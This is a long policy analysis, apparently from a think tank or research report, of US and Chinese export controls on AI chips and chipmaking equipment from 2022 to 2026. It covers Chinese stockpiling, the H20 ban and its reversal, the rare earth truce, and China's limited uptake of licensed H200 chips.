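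In the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, economist Sander Tordoir had little doubt that China was buying ahead of export controls, and called it a "buying spree". ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, gave a different explanation in the company's annual report, quoted by TechPowerUp. He said ASML had for two years delivered far fewer machines to China than customers there had ordered, because it could not make enough. When other customers postponed deliveries in 2023, he said, ASML used the spare machines to fill the old Chinese orders.

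The delivery times support Wennink to some extent. TechNode (2023) reports a wait of six months to a year for chipmaking equipment, so a factory that received a machine in September 2023 had probably ordered it between September 2022 and March 2023. The Dutch government did not announce its restrictions until June, so the factory could not have been responding to the published date, though it may have anticipated the restrictions because the American controls and the January agreement were already known. According to TrendForce, ASML's finance chief expected the new restrictions to reduce the company's Chinese sales in 2024 by only 10% to 15%, so most of the machines that China was buying would stay legal for most buyers.

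Buying also fell surprisingly little after the Dutch deadline. Imports in January and February 2024 were 44.8% lower than in the previous quarter, which implies 58 machines in that quarter. But this compares two months with three, and if the implied figure is right, the monthly rate fell only from about 19 machines to 16. Over the whole of 2024, five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sold China $38 billion of equipment and services. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP based on the toolmakers' own data, found that this was 66% more than in 2022. If factories had only brought forward purchases they would have made anyway, sales should have dropped once the deadline passed. China was clearly also expanding its chip industry with large state subsidies.

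CXMT, China's main maker of computer memory, expected BIS to put it on the Entity List. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that CXMT bought several years' worth of tools in 2024, and that BIS had still not listed it in September 2025. CXMT was growing fast and needed equipment anyway, but the threat of a listing apparently encouraged it to stockpile while blocking none of its purchases.

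### Memory and Huawei's foreign dies

The rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) left time to stock up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, but sellers did not have to comply with the memory controls until 31 December. BIS wanted to give companies time to classify their products and prepare, although it had warned a year earlier that delays let Chinese users build up stocks.

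Patel and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. (A stack is a pile of memory chips that works as one unit.) The Korean company Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million between the announcement and the compliance date. That would be more than half of the total in one month. But they also describe Samsung exporting as much as it could over the full quarter, so some of the 7 million may have left before 2 December. Patel and colleagues blame the American government and the press for advertising the restriction months in advance.

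Huawei used this memory in its Ascend AI processors. Each Ascend 910C, its best model of 2025, also needs two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Many of these came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, although American controls barred it from making them for Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made more than 2.9 million. According to TrendForce, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated over 2 million, enough for a million 910Cs. Both are outside estimates that rely on industry sources.

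Samsung's memory sales before the compliance date were a response to a coming rule, and many of them would not have happened if the rule had taken effect without the delay. Huawei, by contrast, got the dies by evading a ban already in force, so better enforcement would have mattered more than a different timetable.

The stockpiled memory was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, at eight stacks per processor, and the dies were enough for about 1.45 million by the higher estimate. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of that year and the dies by about mid-2026. The memory seems to have lasted somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2026 that Huawei could build about 430,000 more 910Cs from leftover Samsung memory and memory smuggled in during 2025. It assumed that Huawei would use up the stockpile in 2026, roughly two years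 after the rule.

### Announced dates or general uncertainty?

Buying early can be worthwhile whether buyers know the date of new controls or only fear that controls are coming, and the purchases of 2022 to 2024 include both cases. The memory purchases are the clearest response to a known date. Buyers placed the chip orders of August 2023 two months before BIS published its rule, when they had heard only that Washington was considering one. CXMT's purchases came closest to pure precaution.

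These cases provide little evidence about reversals, because none had happened yet. Chinese buyers in 2023 had good reason to expect tighter rules, but they did not know when the rules would come or which products they would cover. Predictable bans also cause stockpiling, so showing that uncertainty led to more of it would require knowing how much stock companies held in months when no new rule was expected. Companies do not publish those figures.

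The dates were not entirely reliable. In 2023, BIS brought forward the restrictions on Nvidia's chips by more than three weeks. The Dutch government had licensed ASML to ship two of its more advanced DUV models during 2023, but it partly revoked the licence shortly before the end of the year, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). The revocation affected only a few customers. In both cases, though, buyers who had counted on the full period lost deliveries, which gives others a reason to order earlier next time.

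Patel and colleagues describe another opportunity to stockpile, which came more from gaps in coordination between allies than from policy reversals. Japan and the Netherlands often follow American equipment controls about six months late, or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese factories can order years' worth of tools from suppliers outside the United States, and Japanese companies charge extra for quick delivery.

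### How quickly a stockpile ages

Some proposals for international AI agreements assume that stockpiling does not work well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could import large numbers of advanced chips only if they complied with international safeguards. Belfield argues that these chips are hard to stockpile because they become outdated within years or even months, so a company without new ones cannot stay competitive. If he is wrong, a country could stockpile chips, break the agreement and still remain competitive.

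The pace of improvement in Nvidia's chips gives a rough idea of the cost of storing them. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit performance doubles every 1.43 years, while release prices double about every 5.03 years. The number of times that performance per dollar doubles in a year is therefore about

1/1.43 − 1/5.03 ≈ 0.5

or once every two years. On this trend a stored chip loses about 29% of its value in the first year and half of it in two, before the cost of storage and interest. That is expensive, but a buyer who expected to pay twice as much for a substitute after a ban would still accept it if the ban seemed likely enough.

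Chips keep their value better in work that depends on memory speed, such as running a finished model for users. Memory bandwidth doubles about every 3.3 years, not much faster than prices rise. By this measure, a stored chip loses roughly 7% of its value a year.

Both calculations assume that the owner could otherwise buy Nvidia's newest product. Under a ban, the owner can buy only what remains available, which may be much worse. Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing performance of the H100, according to Epoch AI. An H800 has essentially the same performance as an H100 for AI arithmetic, so if Tencent could buy new chips only from Huawei, an H800 it bought in 2023 would still be about twice as fast as the best one available in 2026.

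Better software can also make a stockpile last longer. In Tom's Hardware's *China's Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*, Lau pointed out that running Tencent's models twice as efficiently has the same effect as doubling its number of chips. He again said the company had enough chips for several more generations of training.

Belfield's argument is stronger on quantity. He expects that the largest training runs could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 by 2030, which would take tens of millions of H100s or equivalent chips. A reserve of 100,000 A800s would supply very little of that. Tencent met a milder version of the problem in November 2025. Sun reports that it had enough chips for its own use, but Lau said the shortage was holding back its cloud business, because Tencent kept scarce chips for itself instead of renting them out. By then it had also been able to buy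 other Nvidia chips, so its position did not depend on the 2023 stockpile alone.

His claim is about finished chips and applies less well to the equipment and components used to make them. Patel and colleagues note that ASML's older DUV machines can still make 7-nanometre-class chips, which are about as advanced as those Huawei uses, and a factory can run such a machine for years. Memory falls between finished chips and machines. Epoch AI expected Huawei to be using Samsung's 2024 memory stacks in 2026, but only in the older 910C, because they do not suit the newer model that needs HBM.

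A stockpile can therefore delay the effects of a ban, but it does not let a country keep up with the leaders indefinitely. Baidu said it had two years' worth of chips, and Huawei's stockpile of memory chips lasted about as long. A government that cut off supplies to enforce an agreement might have to maintain the ban for that long before a well-stocked buyer felt much pressure. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision about three months later.

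## Controls traded for concessions in 2025

The H20 was the first AI chip that the US government barred from China and then allowed back in. It returned during a trade war in which both governments imposed export controls and then offered to lift them, sometimes within weeks.

### The H20 ban and return

Chinese companies rushed to order H20s partly because they feared a ban. The Information reports that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least $16 billion worth between January and March 2025, nearly as much as Nvidia had earned from all its Chinese sales in the previous financial year. Analysts thought Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for $12 billion, and at that price the new orders came to roughly 1.3 million chips. According to Fortune (2025), companies also wanted H20s to run the cheap and capable models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Fear of a ban and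 demand for DeepSeek's models probably reinforced each other, since a company with more use for the chips had more to lose if it could not get them.

On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to a filing by NVIDIA (2025). Five days later officials added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future".

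Most of the chips on order probably never arrived. NVIDIA (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, less than a third of the value of the orders, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Because it had designed the H20 mainly for China, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It later sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The lack of a grace period limited stockpiling fairly well, although months of rumours had already given buyers time to stock up.

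The ban came a week into a tariff war. President Trump had announced very high tariffs on 2 April, and China had responded in part by requiring licences for seven rare earths, metals that carmakers and chipmakers depend on. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that Washington raised its tariffs on China to 125% on the same day it restricted the H20.

*Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the escalation from there. China's licensing rules slowed rare earth exports to every country. In mid-May, after the Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, China stopped the exports entirely. The United States responded with controls on chip-design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics with no obvious military importance. It also suspended licences for machine tools and aviation equipment.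 In June the two sides agreed that China would license rare earth exports, while the United States would lift the new controls, allow licensed sales of the H20 and, at least implicitly, hold off on further controls.

American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the H20 was part of that bargain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate just after the June talks that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". On 10 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House, and four days later the company announced that it had been assured of licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then suggested that the government had allowed the sales in return for rare earth magnets. Other officials claimed, for the first time according to Rhodium Group, that they had always intended to use the ban as leverage. That claim is hard to reconcile with the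 government's position in April, when it cited the risk of the chips being used in supercomputers and said the restriction would last for the "indefinite future".

Lutnick also had a commercial reason. He wanted to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", which would leave Huawei with fewer customers. Beijing could therefore explain the reversal in at least three ways: its own pressure over minerals, Huang's lobbying, or a real change of mind in Washington about how best to hold Huawei back. Only a change of mind would suggest that the new policy might last.

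The terms changed in August, when Trump said he had made a "little deal" under which Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. According to Fortune (2025), Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies. The government published no regulation to put it into effect, and Nvidia told investors that a demand for a share of revenue could expose it to lawsuits. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. By 27 August, some Chinese customers had held licences for weeks, but Nvidia had not shipped them any H20s.

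Meanwhile, Beijing had begun to discourage purchases. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden features that would let outsiders track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. In August officials pressed Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Rhodium Group had warned in July that Beijing had several tools for this, including energy-efficiency rules from 2024 that technically barred new H20 installations. It also warned that talk of addiction would help Chinese officials who wanted to use those tools.

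Nvidia had thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if the politics allowed. It sold about $50 million, according to TrendForce, and its finance chief blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition. Weak demand for the chip seems an unlikely cause. Wu's *H20 Back in the Chinese Market* reports that Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC at the end of July, which it would hardly have done without interested customers. The low sales are therefore weak evidence about whether Chinese companies, if free to choose, would have rushed to buy before Washington changed its policy again.

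### A fixed limit or a moving one

The argument over the H20 reflected a disagreement about what chip controls are supposed to achieve. Under the Biden administration's approach, which Rhodium Group calls "freeze-in-place", Washington holds China's access to American chips at a fixed level, or lowers it, while American chips keep improving, so the gap grows. Under the alternative, a "sliding scale", Washington lets Nvidia sell better chips to China as Huawei's chips improve, so China stays a certain distance behind.

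In a made-up example, the best American chip has a performance of 10, the export limit is 2 and Huawei's best chip has a performance of 1. Some years later, the American chip has reached 40 and Huawei's 4. If the limit is still 2, Chinese buyers have little use for American imports, and Huawei has the market to itself. The best chip China can get then has a tenth of the American performance. If the limit has risen to 8, China can import a chip with a fifth of the American performance, the same fraction as at the start, and Huawei has to compete with it. Freezing the limit therefore leaves China further behind, but raising it lets Nvidia keep more of the Chinese market.

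Under the older sliding-scale approach, the United States aimed to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of China in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", according to The Wire China, a magazine on the Chinese economy. The first broad controls followed three weeks later.

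Rhodium Group argues that if Washington raises its limit whenever Huawei makes a better chip, Beijing gains a second reason to support Huawei, because each advance also brings in better American chips. In its example, a Huawei chip with a performance of 6 instead of 4 would raise the import limit from 8 to 12. Chinese companies would also keep some domestic suppliers as insurance after the previous three years of export controls.

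Supporters of the sliding scale also tend to compare chip quality and neglect quantity. Rhodium Group cites internal US government estimates that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while others put the figure at 700,000 or more. Even the higher number is well below the million or so H20s that China received in 2024, so Huawei could still be unable to replace the H20 even if it matched the chip's performance.

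Either approach could be predictable. A published formula tying the limit to Huawei's best chip would change the rules often, but buyers could anticipate each change. The administration adopted no such formula. While it was bringing back the H20, BIS was drafting several measures consistent with containment, and on 29 August BIS announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to send equipment to their own plants in China.

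Rhodium Group tries to sort the controls into "foundational" ones, which Washington means to keep, and "transactional" ones, which it imposes to trade away. Limits on chipmaking equipment belong in the first group and the brief controls on design software in the second, but Rhodium could not say where the H20 controls belonged. Beijing could not know either, and the easiest way to find out whether Washington would trade a control away is to make an offer or apply pressure.

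### The Affiliates Rule and the truce

The calm after the June agreement lasted about three months, until BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025. Its blacklists had previously applied only to the companies and addresses they named, so a listed company could often buy through a subsidiary. The rule extended them to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Indirect holdings counted, as Miller & Chevalier explain, and so did combined ones. If one listed company owned 30% of a business and another owned 25%, the business needed the same licences as its owners.

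BIS borrowed the 50% test from the Treasury's financial sanctions and presented it as a way to stop diversion. The test reached a great many companies because the Entity List had grown quickly. According to CSIS, the United States added about ten Chinese companies a year to the list between 2014 and 2018, and 264 in 2024.

Within two weeks China announced a much broader system of rare earth controls. It closely copied the American rules, with its own versions of the 50% test and the foreign direct product rule. Companies anywhere in the world would need Beijing's permission to export goods containing Chinese rare earths. China also added controls on lithium battery technology and certain industrial diamonds (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

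Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute in South Korea at the end of October. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Trump agreed to lower tariffs, while Xi agreed to act against fentanyl ingredients, resume soybean purchases and pause rare earth controls. From 10 November the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and China suspended its October measures. China's April licensing requirements stayed in force. China separately suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are all useful in electronics or weapons.

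BIS made no changes to the Entity List in the first half of 2026, and CSIS found that every export control that might affect China had effectively been on hold since the truce.

The suspensions were due to end in November 2026. In September, during a visit by Xi to Washington, the two sides agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027, and on 9 November BIS and China's commerce ministry each extended their suspensions to that date. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports a similar two-month extension for American organisations that China had blacklisted in April 2025. That suspension only returns them to licensing, so exporters must still apply before supplying them.

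The suspension of the ban on gallium and the other metals now ends later, on 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The 17-day gap gives Beijing time to see what Washington does about the Affiliates Rule before deciding on its own ban.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November without announcing a longer extension. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that they were expected to discuss an extension again at a meeting of G20 leaders in Miami in December. The American rule on chips in third countries and rented computing power took effect on the day they met. China's commerce ministry had already expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the rule, and Beijing had promised to retaliate against such measures. Yet five days later Beijing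 extended the suspension of its metals ban. So far, the truce has held despite the first major tightening of American chip rules since it began.

### The case against trading security rules

Critics of these deals think a government damages a security rule by selling it. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argues that the choice over the H20 was "either all-in or all-out". If the chip was too dangerous for China to have, the government should have kept blocking it, because a payment to the US Treasury did not make it safer. Otherwise, the ban never had a security justification.

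Critics worry mainly about allies. American officials spent years persuading the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to give up Chinese sales and risk retaliation from Beijing, arguing that the technology threatened everyone's security. Matt Axelrod, who led export enforcement at BIS under Biden, recalls in The Wire China that China had always accused the United States of using controls for economic leverage, and that American officials had consistently denied it. The accusation became much harder to deny after the summer of 2025.

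CSIS adds that allies now have to worry about being left with the costs if Washington changes course. Wu writes that companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron bear the commercial burden of each American policy shift, and expects allies to cooperate case by case instead of following a common framework. In April 2026, Chatham House was still complaining, in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, that partners could not plan around such an inconsistent policy.

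These are mostly predictions. Neither Chatham House nor CSIS nor Wu names a control that an ally dropped because of the H20 deal. Allies also had reasons besides the security argument for joining the American controls. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan wanted to keep China from developing military AI, but that its government could also accept lost sales more easily than a conflict with the United States. A country that complies to avoid that conflict may keep complying even if it doubts American motives, but it would probably do no more than it had to and stop when the pressure stopped.

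A government can trade away a rule it adopted for security, so the critics also go too far if they conclude from the trade that the rule was never about security. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties giving up missiles they had built for their security. Whether such a trade is reasonable depends on what the government receives. Rare earths go into American weapons as well as cars, so swapping chips for minerals could be a reasonable exchange of one security interest for another. The 15% is much harder to defend in those terms, because money does not offset a military risk. It also gave the government a financial interest in further sales of the chips it had called dangerous in April.

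### The case for spending leverage

Defenders of the deals can reply that leverage is useless to a government that will never bargain with it. An unnamed Trump administration official told The Wire China that the H20 affair looked worse than it was, because the chip now needed a licence, which it had not under Biden.

The minerals were a real gain, because the spring stoppage had threatened factories in the United States and Europe. China resumed some rare earth sales after the June agreement. The October system would have been much more disruptive, since it covered foreign products as well as direct exports from China, and the truce has kept it out of force for more than a year.

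But the United States was largely regaining what it had before. China had exported rare earths without these licences until April 2025, when it restricted exports in response to American tariffs. China's October measures followed directly from the Affiliates Rule, although such an elaborate system must have taken more than two weeks to prepare. When each side suspended its autumn controls, the United States returned roughly to its position in September, but not fully to its position in early 2025. In November 2026 rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to AsiaOne.

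The truce did not protect America's allies. In January 2026 China imposed export controls on Japan, which processes rare earths and speciality metals for American industry. CSIS calculates that Chinese exports of the controlled products to Japan fell 43% in the first two months and rare earth shipments fell 78%. A Japanese official could reasonably conclude that Washington had secured its own supplies by bargaining with controls it had asked Japan to share.

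Trading a control away does not always undo its effects. The restrictions on chip-design software lasted only a few weeks, from May to July 2025. CSIS reports that Beijing moved funding to Chinese software developers during that time, and that its urgency about replacing the American products did not fade when they came back on sale. The restrictions were too brief to deprive Chinese chip designers of much, but they showed them that Washington could cut them off at any time, for reasons unrelated to anything they had done.

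CSIS would prefer the two governments to negotiate how they use export controls in general, including how they choose items and companies to list and how far their rules apply abroad. It admits that such talks would be arduous. They would at least help each side distinguish ordinary security rules from those introduced to be traded away.

### What Beijing could learn

The H20 ban made the American threat to cut off chips very believable, because Washington imposed it without notice and at a cost of billions of dollars to the country's most valuable company. But Washington gave way within about three months of China's restrictions on rare earths. Whatever part lobbying played, Rhodium Group and Wu both conclude that Beijing now knows it can win exceptions to technology controls when its own leverage is strong. Biden's officials had always treated those controls as non-negotiable.

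Beijing learned much less about how its own conduct might affect its supply of chips. Unlike Truman's ultimatum to the French in 1945, the H20 notice of April 2025 contained no demand. It cited a risk and gave no end date, and officials described it as a bargaining chip only after reaching a deal.

The American promise to supply the H20 looked weak, partly because Washington added a fee a few weeks after giving its assurances and never set out the terms in a regulation. The licensing system was also struggling. BIS had lost at least 30% of its staff working on export policy and licences, according to The Wire China. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of chip and technology companies, 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days for a decision. Even a sincere promise of licences means little if the agency cannot issue them. Beijing never fully tested the promise, because it chose not to let its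 companies depend on it. It showed the same reluctance when Washington later offered the more powerful H200.

The Affiliates Rule probably looked to Beijing like a broken promise. In June the United States had at least implied that it would hold off on new controls, and in September it issued one of the broadest yet. Poor coordination is a more likely explanation than deliberate bad faith. BIS had been drafting the rule since before the H20 decision, and Rhodium Group describes an administration in which different offices pursued different policies at once. Beijing would find it difficult to tell poor coordination from bad faith, and in either case a promise from one American official does not reliably restrain the others. China's response brought the same result as in the summer, this time within six weeks.

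The truce offers a more hopeful lesson. Each government suspended a control it could quickly restore, and the suspensions had matching dates, so neither had to trust the other very far. Both sides kept to the suspensions for a full year and then renewed them. As Miller & Chevalier pointed out before the renewal, the Affiliates Rule would have returned in November 2026 without any action by BIS. That makes the American threat more credible than usual, since Washington has to act to avoid carrying it out.

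The drawback of this arrangement is that neither side gives much. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official quoted by AsiaOne, says that China has learned not to fulfil its promises all at once and will do so "step by step". Holding something back protects Beijing if Washington turns tougher, but it also gives Americans who oppose the truce a reason to say that China is not delivering. The method also works better for regulations than for chips, because either government can reinstate a suspended rule overnight, but Washington cannot take back chips that Chinese companies have already installed.

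## The H200 licence policy and China's refusal to buy

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is a much better chip than the H20, which Beijing had been discouraging its companies from buying since the summer.

The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so it has the same total processing performance (TPP), about 15,800. The H20 scores about 2,370:

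15,800 / 2,370 ≈ 6.7

An H200 has nearly seven times the computing power of an H20, but its memory is only a fifth faster, at 4.8 terabytes per second against 4.0. The H20 already ran finished models well, so the H200 mattered most for training new ones. Chris McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that Huawei did not plan to make a chip as good for at least two years.

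### The terms of sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a regulation on 15 January 2026. A chip qualified for case-by-case review only if it scored below 21,000 TPP, had a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was already on sale in the United States. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualified.

Some of the conditions protect American buyers. Exports must not delay orders from customers in the United States or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally advanced or better chips for them. China and Macau together may receive at most half as much of a product, measured in TPP, as American customers have received since it went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could export 500,000 to China and Macau. The cap rises only while American customers keep buying the same model, so it will almost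 stop rising as they move to newer ones.

Other conditions concern the Chinese buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describe the physical security of the site, and explain how the buyer will keep blacklisted organisations from using the chips over a network. A buyer that rents out computing power must also agree not to share the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on the chips with users the licence does not name, unless BIS allows it. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the clause would forbid this for models trained on licensed H200s. None of the conditions requires a buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to limit what it trains.

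The 25% charge is an import tariff and does not appear in the BIS rule. It applies because the rule requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample of the chips in the United States before export. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must first import the chips, which then incur the 25% tariff, according to a quarterly report by Nvidia (2026). Nvidia cannot avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, because exports from abroad still face a presumption of denial. An import tariff also avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, which had raised doubts about the 15% fee on the H20.

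The new policy was more formal than the H20 arrangement, but it gave buyers little more security. Under the rule, BIS can disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason". Every exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another. BIS can also refuse an application that meets every condition.

### Licences without deliveries

Washington began granting licences in February 2026. By May it had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. The United States allows each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which relays *Financial Times* reporting. That would allow as many as a million chips in total, although Nvidia describes the licensed quantities as "small amounts".

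Very few of these chips reached China in the first half of the year, because the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, also had to approve each purchase. In July The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited quantities for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which repeats that report.

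The first substantial deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s on the mainland. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run so many chips. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there.

Nvidia earned little from the new policy. In August it reported that the Chinese government had restricted sales and that the company had made only "a fraction of the allowed shipments". Sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, made up less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue from May to July, or less than $0.9 billion. Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200s and purchase commitments. For the next quarter, Nvidia (2026) forecast no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

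Sales turned out much better than that. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was only 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, whereas China had once accounted for as much as a quarter of such revenue. Some of the chips sold may have stayed in Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China. Most of the 600,000 chips stored there probably remained unsold. The $2.4 billion cannot have paid for all of them, because that would be only $4,000 each, about a third of the price of an H20.

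On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not say why, or whether shipments would resume. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter again assumed no revenue from Chinese data-centre processors, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Because the August forecast had been wrong, this one would be weak evidence without Kress's statement.

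Beijing's import limits could explain the halt, but so could changes at Nvidia. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned the week before, although he returned as chief executive on 23 November. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the board announced a new committee on national security and export controls on the day Kress spoke. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The American rule of 16 November is a less likely cause, since it mainly concerned third countries and rented computing power.

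### Why so few chips reached China

Chinese companies wanted more H200s than they could get. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne.

The American conditions probably did little to reduce sales. Nvidia said it had been unable to pass any of the 25% tariff on to its customers, so the tariff cut Nvidia's profit but did not raise the price for customers. The volume cap did not limit sales either, because Nvidia had licences for more chips than it could deliver. The clauses on model weights and remote users may have put some companies off, but Washington had approved about ten buyers and most of their chips still did not arrive. Nvidia blames Beijing, and it has little reason to do so falsely, since it needs Beijing's goodwill to sell anything in China.

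Beijing's approvals suggest it was protecting Chinese chipmakers. Officials allowed some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and wanted companies to use domestic processors to run finished models. That gives Huawei and others a large market for the chips they can already make. Nvidia also says Beijing has encouraged the company's customers to buy from Chinese competitors.

But one set of orders does not fit this explanation well. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are less powerful and comply with the American limits. At list price the orders were worth more than $35 billion, nearly fifteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October. Beijing could still block the orders, but if it lets the cards in, they will take a great deal of business from Chinese chipmakers.

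A Chinese company that expects another cut-off has a good reason to buy H200s quickly. The Chinese government also has to consider which suppliers would be left afterwards. Every H200 sold in China takes revenue from the domestic chipmakers the country would then need, so fear of another American reversal can be a reason to protect those chipmakers. Nvidia warns investors that Washington "may again change the export control rules at any time", and that some of its licences have been temporary.

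However, Beijing might have refused the H200 even if Washington had kept a steady ban for three years and then lifted it for good, so the refusal does not prove that unstable policy was the cause. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, so Beijing had once let the company dominate. But the controls themselves gave China a reason to build up its own chipmakers, and chipmakers that grow up without foreign competition will usually want to stay protected.

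Security worries seem to be a less important reason for China's refusal. Chinese officials had already accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia traces those accusations to American bills that would have required special features in its chips. Sending every H200 shipment through an American laboratory could only add to the suspicion. But Chinese officials let ByteDance and Tencent have H200s on the mainland, and they wanted companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, where a backdoor would work just as well.

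Beijing may also have been holding out for better chips. Michael Horowitz, another Council on Foreign Relations expert, predicted in December 2025 that China might reject the H200 and then ask for Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. China's antitrust regulators had already found, in a preliminary ruling that September, that Nvidia discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them chips weakened to meet American rules. That complaint would be hard to settle without better chips. But Beijing began allowing H200 imports in August 2026, which suggests that it was not simply refusing them until Washington improved its offer.

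The evidence best fits the explanation that Beijing is protecting Chinese chipmakers, probably in part because it fears a cut-off. Its future decisions could show how much that fear matters. If Beijing wants to protect the industry whatever Washington does, it would probably tighten its import limits as Chinese chips improve. If it mainly fears a cut-off, it would probably relax them once the American promise to supply chips becomes harder to break, for example because Congress has written it into law, even if the chip on offer stays the same. An offer of Blackwell chips on the existing uncertain terms would test whether Beijing is refusing the H200 to bargain for better chips. If its main concern is security, Beijing would probably let companies import as many chips as they want, provided the chips pass its own inspection.

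The RTX cards may provide an earlier test of China's motives. If China blocks them, that would strongly suggest it is protecting its own chipmakers, since the cards are not subject to the H200's licence terms or its inspection in the United States. If China lets them in, that would count against both protection and the fear of a cut-off, because Washington could stop sales of these cards as suddenly as it stopped sales of the H20.

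### Two forecasts

Opponents of the H200 decision, some of whom backed bills in Congress to limit such sales, expected it to strengthen Chinese AI considerably. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026, China could add at least three times as much AI computing power that year as it would without them. He thought this could let DeepSeek and other Chinese developers catch up with the leading American companies, and let China build data centres abroad that compete with American ones.

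Far fewer chips arrived than McGuire's figure of three million. Nvidia's licensed sales from late April to late October were at most about $3.3 billion. Even at the H20's price of roughly $12,000, that would buy only 275,000 chips, less than a tenth of McGuire's figure, and the H200 costs considerably more. The sales were still not trivial, because 100,000 H200s have as much computing performance as 670,000 H20s, or about two-thirds of what China received in 2024.

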